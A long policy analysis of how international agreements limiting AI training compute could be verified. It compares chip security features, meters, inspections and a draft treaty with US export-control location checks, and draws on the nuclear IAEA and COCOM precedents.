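Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would rely on different evidence, so a state that evaded one could still be caught by another. They argue that any one layer, if complete, could verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved basic software and signs a record of its work | Simple versions are common, but probably too weak to resist a state |
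| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The analysis is unsolved, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | The analysis is unsolved, and somebody must build the meters and trusted computers |
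| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use now, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

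Security features in the chip would give the clearest view of its work, because the chip itself would sign the record, but they would also be the hardest to fix. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers can correct some flaws with new software, but a flaw in the circuit would require replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

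Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because they are separate from the chip. Both sides could agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, but does not deal with hidden chips.

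To check a declared training run, inspectors could choose a short stretch at random and rerun it. The developer would supply the data, the code and a copy of the model from the start of that stretch. If the rerun produced nearly the same model as the developer had declared, the declaration would be more believable. A developer might fake the copies, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes.

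The developer would also worry about theft, since the model and code are trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded computer room, where the inspectors would control the computers and the developer's side would control the walls, the cables and what people carried out. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, would leave the room.

The power meters are meant to detect work that the developer did not declare, which repeating the declared work would not reveal. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 90% of that, 720,000 chip-hours are left over. At the speed used in the table of hidden sites, that is enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than double the strictest limit. A meter that was wrong by 10% could therefore miss a serious violation.

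Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect bigger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A system designed for violations of that size suits a limit of 10²⁷ operations well, but if the limit were 10²⁴, a state could exceed it by a factor of nearly 40 before reaching that size.

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can expose hidden chips or forbidden work. They rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project could use a much smaller, carefully chosen team, and may need even fewer people as AI does more of the work. But it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

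Britain's AI Security Institute, with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, has piloted an early version of the technology for safety tests. The pilot used Confidential Computing to test a model while protecting both sides' secrets. This is encouraging for tests in which everyone cooperates, but testing a developer determined to cheat would be much harder.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every way of cheating that they identified. But engineers have not yet built many of the systems this would require, and nobody can be sure how well they would resist a real attack. If states needed an agreement next year, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and spies to verify it.

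### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed chip rules among these proposals. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and a technical body would run the checks.

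The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ to train its V3 model. The draft would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

The main rules for chips are:

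- Any group with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored site.
- Each country has 120 days to find these groups, move them if necessary, and submit a chip register. The register lists each group's location and the type, number, connections and available serial numbers of its chips. The country must update it at least every 90 days.
- Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for the technical body's approval.
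- Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.
- Monitors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
- If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch it off.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. Sixteen would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner could not easily break the ban with a group small enough to escape monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private individuals would fall outside the monitoring system.

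The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic. Under the draft's own timetable, the authorities would monitor sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would then have two years to find groups of 16 to 100. This slower schedule is more realistic, but for two years a state could plausibly say that it had not found some of its chips yet. A hundred of those chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in four months.

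The draft would let people go on using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because training with the usual methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. The 2024 verification study gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to everything else, which could answer users' questions but would be very inefficient as part of a larger training run. New training methods that need less communication would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft also bans research into them.

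Running a model, even without training it further, may also be dangerous if the model can do AI research. Scher and colleagues thought that models in August 2025 were probably not good enough at this for it to matter much. AI systems now do a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a treaty today would probably have to include monitoring of what people ask models to do, which is harder and more intrusive than detecting training.

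If a country suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but it wouldn't prove anything. It would be better to let each of them order a few inspections a year without the other's consent.

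### When the opponent is a government

Imperfect checks may be enough to deter a smuggler, who needs to make a profit, but a government may consider a secret AI project worth almost any price. The 2024 verification study assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks, so it aims for checks that would make cheating far more expensive or slow, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

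A state also controls its own territory. It can put a data centre inside a military base and refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over it. Electricity records could reveal an unusual user, but inspectors would need the local power company's cooperation, and the government could tell the company what to hand over. Satellites can pass overhead without permission, but they cannot see inside a building.

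A government could also use its control of networks to cut the connection to a group of chips and blame a fault. It could stop its companies from installing an update that tracks the chips, or use a copied key to hide a chip's move within the country. Checks under the Chip Security Act mainly need to show that a chip is outside China, but checks under a treaty with China would need to show which building in China the chip was in.

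Verification also depends on who made the chip. Under export controls, the United States has to trust attestations from American companies that it regulates. Under a treaty, it would also have to trust chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei, and China would have to trust Nvidia's. Either government might secretly order a manufacturer to certify false keys or put a backdoor in the security features. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing scans of finished chips with their published designs, but engineers do not yet know how to do this reliably, so it is safer to rely on separate devices that both sides have inspected.

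Inspectors and informants are also easier for a government to obstruct. BIS can stop sales to a company that refuses a visit, but that threat means less to a state that makes its own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a violation in itself. A government can watch its staff and imprison anyone who talks. The draft agreement offers informants and their families asylum, but they would have to leave the country first.

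Hiding a large project would still be risky. A state could put a data centre underwater to escape satellites, for instance, but few companies have built one, and someone at any of them might reveal the project. The other side's intelligence agencies would also have far more money and staff than BIS has for catching smugglers.

If verifiers did find a secret site, they would still have to work out who was responsible. It might be a private company that had also deceived its own government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that reported the site promptly would probably be innocent, while one that had kept quiet would have to explain why.

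## How much of an anti-smuggling system could a treaty reuse?

A treaty could reuse most of the methods in a US anti-smuggling system, but few of its records. The system would probably cover less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and it would not show what the chips were computing. The parties would have to count most chips from scratch and add checks on how owners use them.

### A chance to test the tools

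Avellar and Grunewald argue that developing checks for export controls is "an opportunity to test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements", and would also help catch smugglers in the meantime. They claim BIS could gain useful experience, not that an international body could take over its system.

IAPS had already suggested in 2024 that location features "could unlock new governance mechanisms". Many of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suit both domestic and international rules, so early work on them could be useful even if states never sign an agreement. The paper adds that states may be more willing to negotiate once they know they can check each other's compliance. Export controls could also help by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, which would reduce how many governments had to take part.

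The needs of an anti-smuggling system and a treaty overlap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop barred customers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't provide any of these abilities, and a treaty would need versions of all three.

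However, Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner. Under a treaty, the owner might be working for the government under suspicion. Success against smugglers would show that a method works in real data centres, but would be weak evidence that a state couldn't defeat it.

BIS could make the test more informative by paying a government laboratory to attack the system and by recording how often chips in their permitted locations fail the check. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require particular ones, which would allow the methods to be compared directly. But BIS might keep the results secret to avoid helping smugglers, in which case treaty negotiators in other countries would learn little from them.

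### What would carry over?

| Part of the US system | What carries over | What must change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and keys | Signed replies that prove which chip answered | Keys must resist a government laboratory | Keys that both sides trust, especially for older and Chinese-made chips |
| Chip register | The format and the rules for updating it | Each party must list chips on its own territory | Most of the world's chips |
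| Landmark servers | The equipment and software | Both sides must control the servers, and some must be inside China and the United States | A reliable way to place a chip in one building |
| Site audits | Checklists, random samples and trained staff | Each side must admit inspectors whom the other trusts | A way to search undeclared sites |
| Procedures for alerts | Time limits and steps for following up | Both parties must receive the alerts | An agreed response when a government gives no good explanation |

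**Chip identity and keys.** A treaty could use the same signed replies, but the signing keys would need much stronger protection. A smuggler gains from extracting a key only if it costs less than the profit on the chip, but a government could spend far more.

Even a government would have trouble extracting thousands of keys one at a time. It would probably prefer to steal the manufacturer's certifying key, or order a manufacturer on its own territory to certify false keys. Testers should therefore measure how much it would cost to fake 10,000 chips, as well as whether a laboratory can fake one.

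A register of chip locations is one of the most common features of treaty proposals. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include one, and seven include on-site inspectors. But the Chip Security Act makes a register optional, so Commerce could build the rest of the system without the part a treaty would most need.

If Commerce does build one, Avellar and Grunewald want it to cover re-exports from third countries, but they doubt that every foreign government would cooperate. A treaty could oblige its members to cooperate. The parties would also have to record who rents each chip as well as who owns it, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An inspector would need the rental records to know which company might be training a new model.

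Replacing the landmark servers would cost little, but who controls them is a bigger problem. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the servers and let BIS ask exporters or chip users to start each check. They warn that anyone who takes over a server can falsify the times it records. China would have no reason to trust servers that an American company runs for an American agency. Each side could instead place its own server at every agreed location, time the same chips and compare the results.

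The servers would also be in the wrong places for a treaty. BIS needs them in cities such as Singapore and Bangkok to show that a chip is not in China. A treaty would need them near declared sites in China and the United States, where the parties would have to measure network delays again.

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of timing checks and physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner. The simulations were about smuggling, and the result might not hold against a government that could build unusually fast private links to make a chip look nearer than it is. A treaty would probably need a larger share of its budget to go to inspectors.

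Experience from site audits would be especially useful to a treaty. Inspectors who had checked 200 foreign data centres would know how long it takes to find a particular chip in a rack, how often an honest company's records contain mistakes, and which tests expose a dummy server. They could teach this to an international team.

BIS does not have such a corps yet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists. An export audit is only a visit, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require continuous checks at declared sites. The method would depend on how likely a site was to do AI work and how sensitive it was for national security. Export auditors would learn little about inspecting military data centres, because few of their customers would run one.

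The procedures for alerts would need the most political work. BIS can decide on its own to follow up a missing reply with a phone call, then a video check, then a visit. Under a treaty, if 500 chips failed to reply, one government would be questioning another, and a false alarm could damage relations. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out what should happen after someone detects a violation. The parties would have to settle that before the first alert, including how long a government has to explain and what the other may do if it doesn't. Records of ordinary failures under the US system would help them choose a reasonable deadline.

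### Which chips would the system leave out?

Most of the world's AI computing power stays in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of it has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18% to the rest of the world. It bases these figures on customs records and estimates of Chinese production.

The American share is growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the same data. The method works because companies in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so most of these chips appear in one set of customs records.

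The groups in the table below overlap, so their shares do not add up to 100%. For example, a chip smuggled into China may also be one that Nvidia sold before the rule.

| Group of chips | Share of world AI computing power | Would the US system cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the United States | About 72% since 2022 | No |
| In China, from all sources | About 10% since 2022 | Mostly no |
| In other countries | About 18% since 2022 | Only chips exported, resold or moved after the rule |
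| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | About 3% of all sales to that date | No |
| Made by Huawei | Under 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 | No |
| Sold before the rule | All at first, about 30% after one year and 9% after two | Only if the owner resells or moves them across a border |

The smuggling share is Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents divided by the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The sales figure is from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

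The last row depends on how fast the world adds chips. Total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued, the chips already sold when a rule began would make up about 30% of the total (1 ÷ 3.3) a year later and about 9% after two years. The number of these older chips would still fall only as they wore out.

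These figures give a rough limit on the system's coverage. If 18% of the world's computing power remains outside the United States and China, and all the new chips there comply, the system would cover about an eighth of the world's total after one year and about a sixth after two. Chips that the United States licenses for sale to China might add a little. But if Commerce relied on audits instead of a register, it might have no central record of even these chips.

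It makes sense for export enforcement to leave out chips in the United States, because they are where the government wants them, even if the buyer is foreign. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that two such companies have Chinese owners, but a check on exported chips would not apply to the machines they keep in California. A treaty would have to cover those machines, along with every other large group of chips in the country.

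Adding the American chips may be easier than it sounds. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They presumably keep good inventories, so a law requiring the five companies to submit them could fill much of the gap in the register. The companies also own data centres abroad, so the register would have to record where each chip was.

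China's chips would be harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But within China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The US system would therefore leave out China's main supplier as well as its smuggled chips.

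Outsiders may also be underestimating the total. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that data on Chinese computing systems were lower limits, because they included only verified systems and China discloses little. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. A treaty register would therefore need to record each chip's model as well as its serial number.

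### How many chips would a hidden project need?

A gap in coverage matters only if someone could use the missing chips to break the treaty. Suppose the treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a state wants to finish one in 100 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and in practice might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips is:

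10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

That is about 3% of a register of one million H100s. A state would need only about 12,000 chips if it used 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Allowing 200 days instead of 100 would halve the number needed in either case.

Training methods also improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could get the same capability with about 4,800 chips after one year and about 800 after two. The table shows how this would affect two ways of finding the chips. It assumes that 1,000 chips use 1 megawatt of power, and the last column uses the sampling formula for random inspections.

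| When the run takes place | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of a one-million-chip register | Power use | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 2.9% | 29 megawatts | About 100 |
| A year later | 4,800 | 0.5% | 5 megawatts | About 620 |
| Two years later | 800 | 0.08% | 0.8 megawatts | About 3,700 |

Satellites could find a hidden 29-megawatt site unless the state took care to disguise it. A year later, the state would need a site of less than 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite detection starts to fail. With the slower, threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assumed, the state would still need about 9,600 chips after a year, and the site would be only just below that level.

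The random checks would detect only registered chips that had gone missing. If the state had never registered the hidden chips, inspectors could check every entry and find nothing wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten describe about 3.4 million chips outside China whose owners Epoch AI had not individually identified. Many probably belong to small, ordinary companies, but 29,000 chips would be less than 1% of them.

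Innocent faults would make the search harder. Suppose repairs or network failures kept 0.3% of a million registered chips, or 3,000, from responding at any time. A sudden loss of 29,000 would be easy to tell apart from these faults, but a state that needed only 4,800 chips could remove a few dozen at a time and report each group as broken. The draft treaty would prevent this by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and BIS could usefully test a similar rule for exports.

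The example also shows that a treaty would need a much stricter standard. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If location checks had stopped 90% of them, BIS could fairly have called the system a great success, but the remaining 48,000 would still have been enough for the forbidden run if one developer had collected them all.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations might already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The treaty in this example would have allowed all of those training runs. Forbidding them would require a lower limit, which a hidden project could break with fewer chips.

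On the other hand, a secret project would need chips for more than its final training run. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers run many experiments before they settle on a method. A state that lacked the best methods would have to discover or steal them, and it could not count on the full sixfold gain until it did. But if the treaty allowed small runs, the state might do some experiments openly on declared chips and use the hidden site only for the final run.

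### Why doesn't a chip's location show its use?

A location check doesn't show what a chip is being used for, because the chip responds to a timed challenge in the same way whether it is training a dangerous model, recommending videos or sitting idle. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* makes a similar argument against tracking exported chips, and the argument applies even more strongly to a treaty.

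Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that American-designed chips and American cloud services are helping Chinese AI models reach customers. Every chip involved could be in an approved building. If a treaty required safety tests before release, a developer could run an untested model on such chips and still pass every location check.

To learn about use, the parties would have to add other functions. Each would reveal more about the owner's business than a location check does:

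- **Records of computing supplied.** Auditors would work out how much computing power each cloud customer had used.
- **Secure meters.** A tamper-resistant counter inside the chip would record how many operations it had done, so that inspectors did not have to rely on the owner's records.
- **Proof of connections.** Encrypted links would show which chips were working together, because a large training run needs many chips to exchange data quickly.
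- **Memory snapshots.** A secure processor would save samples of the chip's memory, and inspectors would compare them with the work that the owner had declared.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss meters and proof of connections, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the snapshots. None of these three mechanisms is a small extension of a timing check, which needs only a signature from the chip.

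Records of computing supplied are the closest to being ready. Avellar and Grunewald would have each cloud provider use this formula for every customer:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer uses. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation can do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider reports 20%, the record will show only half of them. Providers that cannot measure utilisation could estimate it from power use or assume a standard value. An inspector who suspected cheating should assume the highest plausible figure.

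Under this plan, providers would report twice a year. That might be enough for export enforcement, but the 100-day run in the example could begin and end between two reports. A treaty would need more frequent reporting, perhaps every week for the largest customers. Providers would also have to share information, because a customer could divide its work among five companies and look small to each. Sharing would be difficult among American companies, and harder if some providers were Chinese.

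The remote access rule of November 2026 has made such records more useful to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald wrote their report before export rules directly regulated cloud access, and described these audits as a tool for possible future limits. BIS now restricts how much computing capacity a data centre with controlled chips may supply to Chinese companies. But its limit applies to the capacity available at one time, while a limit on training applies to the total work done over weeks or months. Auditors could check either limit if they recorded both the number of chips and the hours of use.

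### Should the Chip Security Act lead to these functions?

The Act's study of stronger mechanisms could lead from location checks to checks on how the chips are used. The later House drafts no longer mention workload verification, but Commerce could still choose to study it and then require it.

O'Gara and colleagues argue for building early because a new function takes years to design and put into production, so researchers cannot wait until governments need it. They want researchers to prepare tools that governments can later decide whether to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly estimated in 2024 that the vast majority of its methods needed years of further work, and it listed tracking existing chips and building jointly trusted data centres among the tasks to start early.

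Fast growth in the number of chips weakens one part of this argument. At the present rate, a function built into every new chip from today would be in about 70% of the world's computing power after one year and 91% after two. Governments could therefore wait longer than they could with slower-growing equipment, provided that the design was finished, because they cannot hurry design and testing. The 9% still without the function after two years would also be many millions of chips, far more than a hidden project would need.

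Checks on use could also help trade. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how customers used exported chips, it might not need to control sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. O'Gara and colleagues make the same argument but expect governments to demand extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls.

The main argument against using the Act to require reports on training is that Congress has presented it as a law against smuggling. A data centre owner in Malaysia who agrees to show that the chips are still there has not agreed to show an American agency how much training customers do. If Commerce used the same law to require that, owners would have good reason to suspect the next location update as well, and some might resist even the location check because of the requirements that could follow. CSIS already asks whether the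 Act's controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

More detailed monitoring could also do harm. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use these mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Baker and colleagues worry that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They would limit it to very large uses of AI chips, and would require several parties to approve any action by a tool that can both check a chip and restrict it. The Chip Security Act gives the decisions to one department of one government and doesn't require joint approval.

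Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power. A rule that measured only large uses could miss them. If it did, BIS would have imposed an intrusive check on every big customer without solving the problem that best justified it.

Research into these functions is easier to justify than using this Act to make them compulsory. Congress would learn from a study how accurate the methods were and what they would reveal, and no owner would have to install anything. Commerce could test the methods in American data centres whose owners volunteered, which would also give the United States experience of being inspected. If the tests went well, Congress could decide in a separate law whether to require checks on use, for what purpose and with what limits. That would be slower than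 letting Commerce extend the Act, but an owner who accepted a location check would know that it could not become a workload check without a public vote in Congress.

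## Would rival states accept checks that began as a US export control?

China would almost certainly refuse to join the American anti-smuggling system as it stands. It might accept similar checks if both countries controlled them and they applied equally to American sites. The United States set a partial precedent in the 1960s, when it handed many of its own nuclear inspections to an international agency. But it had supplied the reactors it was inspecting, whereas it is withholding its best AI chips from China. In talks from September to November 2026, the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but public accounts do not mention verification.

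### Why China would object

The US system exists to show that chips are not in China. If China joined, it would help enforce a policy it wants to end. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023, opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also calls for AI that stays under human control and that people can review, monitor and trace. So China officially supports the aims of many safety rules but rejects chip controls.

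In Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control, and looser chip controls were among his main requests, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the UN Security Council the same week, Pakistan said that countries must not use safety measures as "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. If the United States presented its location checks as a safety measure, Chinese diplomats could make Pakistan's argument and expect some support.

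China would also have to rely on an American company. If a data centre near Beijing with 20,000 Nvidia chips used Nvidia's present software, Nvidia would check the chips' signatures and keep the results in its own cloud service, and an American court could order the company to hand them over. If Nvidia reported that 500 chips had gone missing, China would have no independent measurement to dispute the report. In a war, an enemy could also use a list of China's largest AI data centres to choose targets.

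Chinese law adds an obstacle. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation in China needs official approval before it gives data stored there to a foreign law enforcement agency. The government could approve such transfers, but a data centre's owner could not agree to them alone.

Chinese engineers could not fully inspect the system either, because much of the chips' firmware is secret. China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, so it is unlikely to trust the company's account of what the firmware does.

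China accepts some foreign inspections. Since 2004, an understanding between the US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry has let American officials visit Chinese buyers of some controlled goods. The ministry arranges and joins the visits. In August 2023, after completing such checks, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security removed 27 Chinese organisations from its list of buyers whose reliability it could not confirm, which made it easier for them to buy American goods.

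China also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants in both China and the United States. So China has allowed visits in return for trade, and has accepted international inspections that also applied to its rivals. At present, the US chip checks offer China neither trade in return nor inspections that apply to its rivals too.

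### What would buyers in Asia and the Gulf want?

Most of the chips checked under the Chip Security Act would be in countries that are friendly to the United States but also trade heavily with China. A treaty would need the same governments to help search for hidden data centres.

Malaysia has tracked some chips itself since July 2025, when it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone exporting advanced American AI chips or shipping them through the country. It would probably find it easier to have its own officials run location checks and share the results than to let an American agency collect signals from Malaysian buildings. The IAEA divides the work in a similar way, with each country keeping its own accounts of nuclear material and international inspectors checking them.

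Singapore enforces export controls that groups of countries have agreed on, but says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. It can still act when smugglers break its own laws. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. An international agreement might therefore give Singapore a stronger reason to enforce location checks than an act of the US Congress would.

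The Gulf states have been the most willing to accept American conditions in return for technology. G42 and Humain agreed to security and reporting requirements when Commerce approved their chip purchases in 2025. The United Arab Emirates made a similar bargain over nuclear power in 2009, when it promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

A Gulf buyer that has spent billions of dollars on a data centre may worry less about the checks than about whether passing them will secure the next delivery. An export licence covers only the goods named in it, and the United States has often changed its chip rules. A treaty could promise continued deliveries to sites that pass inspection.

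### How American nuclear inspections became international

Nuclear inspections also began as one country's conditions for supplying technology. President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow it. The United States signed its first agreement, with Turkey, in 1955 and had about 40 by the end of the decade. The early agreements typically covered a research reactor and a few kilograms of enriched uranium.

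In return, the other country promised not to use the reactor or the fuel for weapons. Under the stronger agreements, the United States could review a reactor's design, demand operating records, send inspectors, and take back the material it had supplied if the country broke the promise. Like a BIS officer in a Malaysian data centre today, an American inspector at a Japanese reactor in 1960 worked for the government that had allowed the sale.

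The IAEA came into being in 1957. Its founding statute allowed it to take over the inspections under an existing agreement if the countries concerned asked it to. But it first needed rules for inspecting reactors, and its board approved a set for small ones in 1961. In September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first three-party agreement to transfer inspections in this way. Such a transfer had four main parts:

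1. The two governments gave the IAEA a list of the equipment and material that their own agreement covered.
2. The IAEA applied its rules to everything on the list and sent its own inspectors.
3. The supplier suspended its inspection rights while the IAEA was doing the work.
4. If the IAEA stopped, the supplier could use its old rights again.

The last part reduced the risk for the United States, which could see how well the IAEA worked without permanently giving up its own inspections. The agency took over many more bilateral agreements during the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, then greatly widened its task by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material, including material that no foreign supplier had provided.

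Several conditions made the transfer possible. Customers wanted reactors and fuel, and could get them by accepting inspections. The United States wanted other suppliers to apply the same rules, because otherwise customers could buy from whichever country had the loosest ones. Outsiders also found international inspectors more convincing than American ones. The Soviet Union, for example, had little reason to believe an American report that an American ally was following the rules.

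The United States also accepted some inspections at home, opening four small reactors to the IAEA in 1962 and a commercial power station in Massachusetts in 1964. These inspections revealed little about American nuclear weapons, but they gave the new inspectors practice and made it harder for customers to complain that only they had to accept foreign inspectors.

The Soviet Union at first opposed the IAEA's inspections, but in 1963 it supported extending the rules to large reactors. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as evidence that a severe threat can make even rivals cooperate quickly. The Soviet shift came after the crisis, but that does not prove the crisis caused it.

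Some countries resisted nuclear inspections for reasons that chip buyers would recognise. At the 1956 conference that agreed the IAEA's statute, India's Homi Bhabha argued that inspections would fall on countries that needed foreign help while the nuclear powers escaped them. West Germany and Japan later worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those important to national security. The agreement to implement his offer did not come into force until 1980.

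### Why COCOM never became an inspection system

An export-control system can also last for decades without leading to shared inspections. COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in 1950. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on which goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. It had no treaty and no inspectors, so each member enforced the rules on its own companies.

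COCOM members could check some deliveries. The importing country's government could certify that it would control any re-export, and later confirm that the goods had arrived. But a delivery certificate did not show where a machine was a year later. The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap.

The system also depended on honest paperwork. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The documents for the sale described less capable equipment, and COCOM found out only after an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to it in 1985.

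COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia, but not China, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange information about some sales, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Wassenaar has no inspectors, and the American limits on AI chips are not on its common list.

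COCOM differed from the IAEA mainly in what it offered the countries being checked. A country that accepted nuclear inspections got a reactor, but the Soviet Union would have gained nothing by helping COCOM check that forbidden computers had not reached Moscow. Russia later joined COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but only to coordinate sales to other countries, and membership did not require it to open its own factories.

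### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Chip Security Act uses methods like those of the early nuclear agreements, but for a purpose closer to COCOM's. The nuclear precedent therefore applies better to some countries than to others. Gulf buyers are like Japan in 1963, since they get advanced technology by accepting conditions. China's position is more like the Soviet Union's under COCOM.

| Condition for the transfer | Nuclear inspections in the 1960s | AI chip checks now |
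|---|---|---|
| What the inspected country gains | Reactors and fuel | Chips for approved buyers, but not the best ones for China |
| International body ready to take over | The IAEA | None |
| Inspections in the United States | A few civilian reactors | None under the Act |
| Support from the main rival | Soviet support from 1963 | No public Chinese support |

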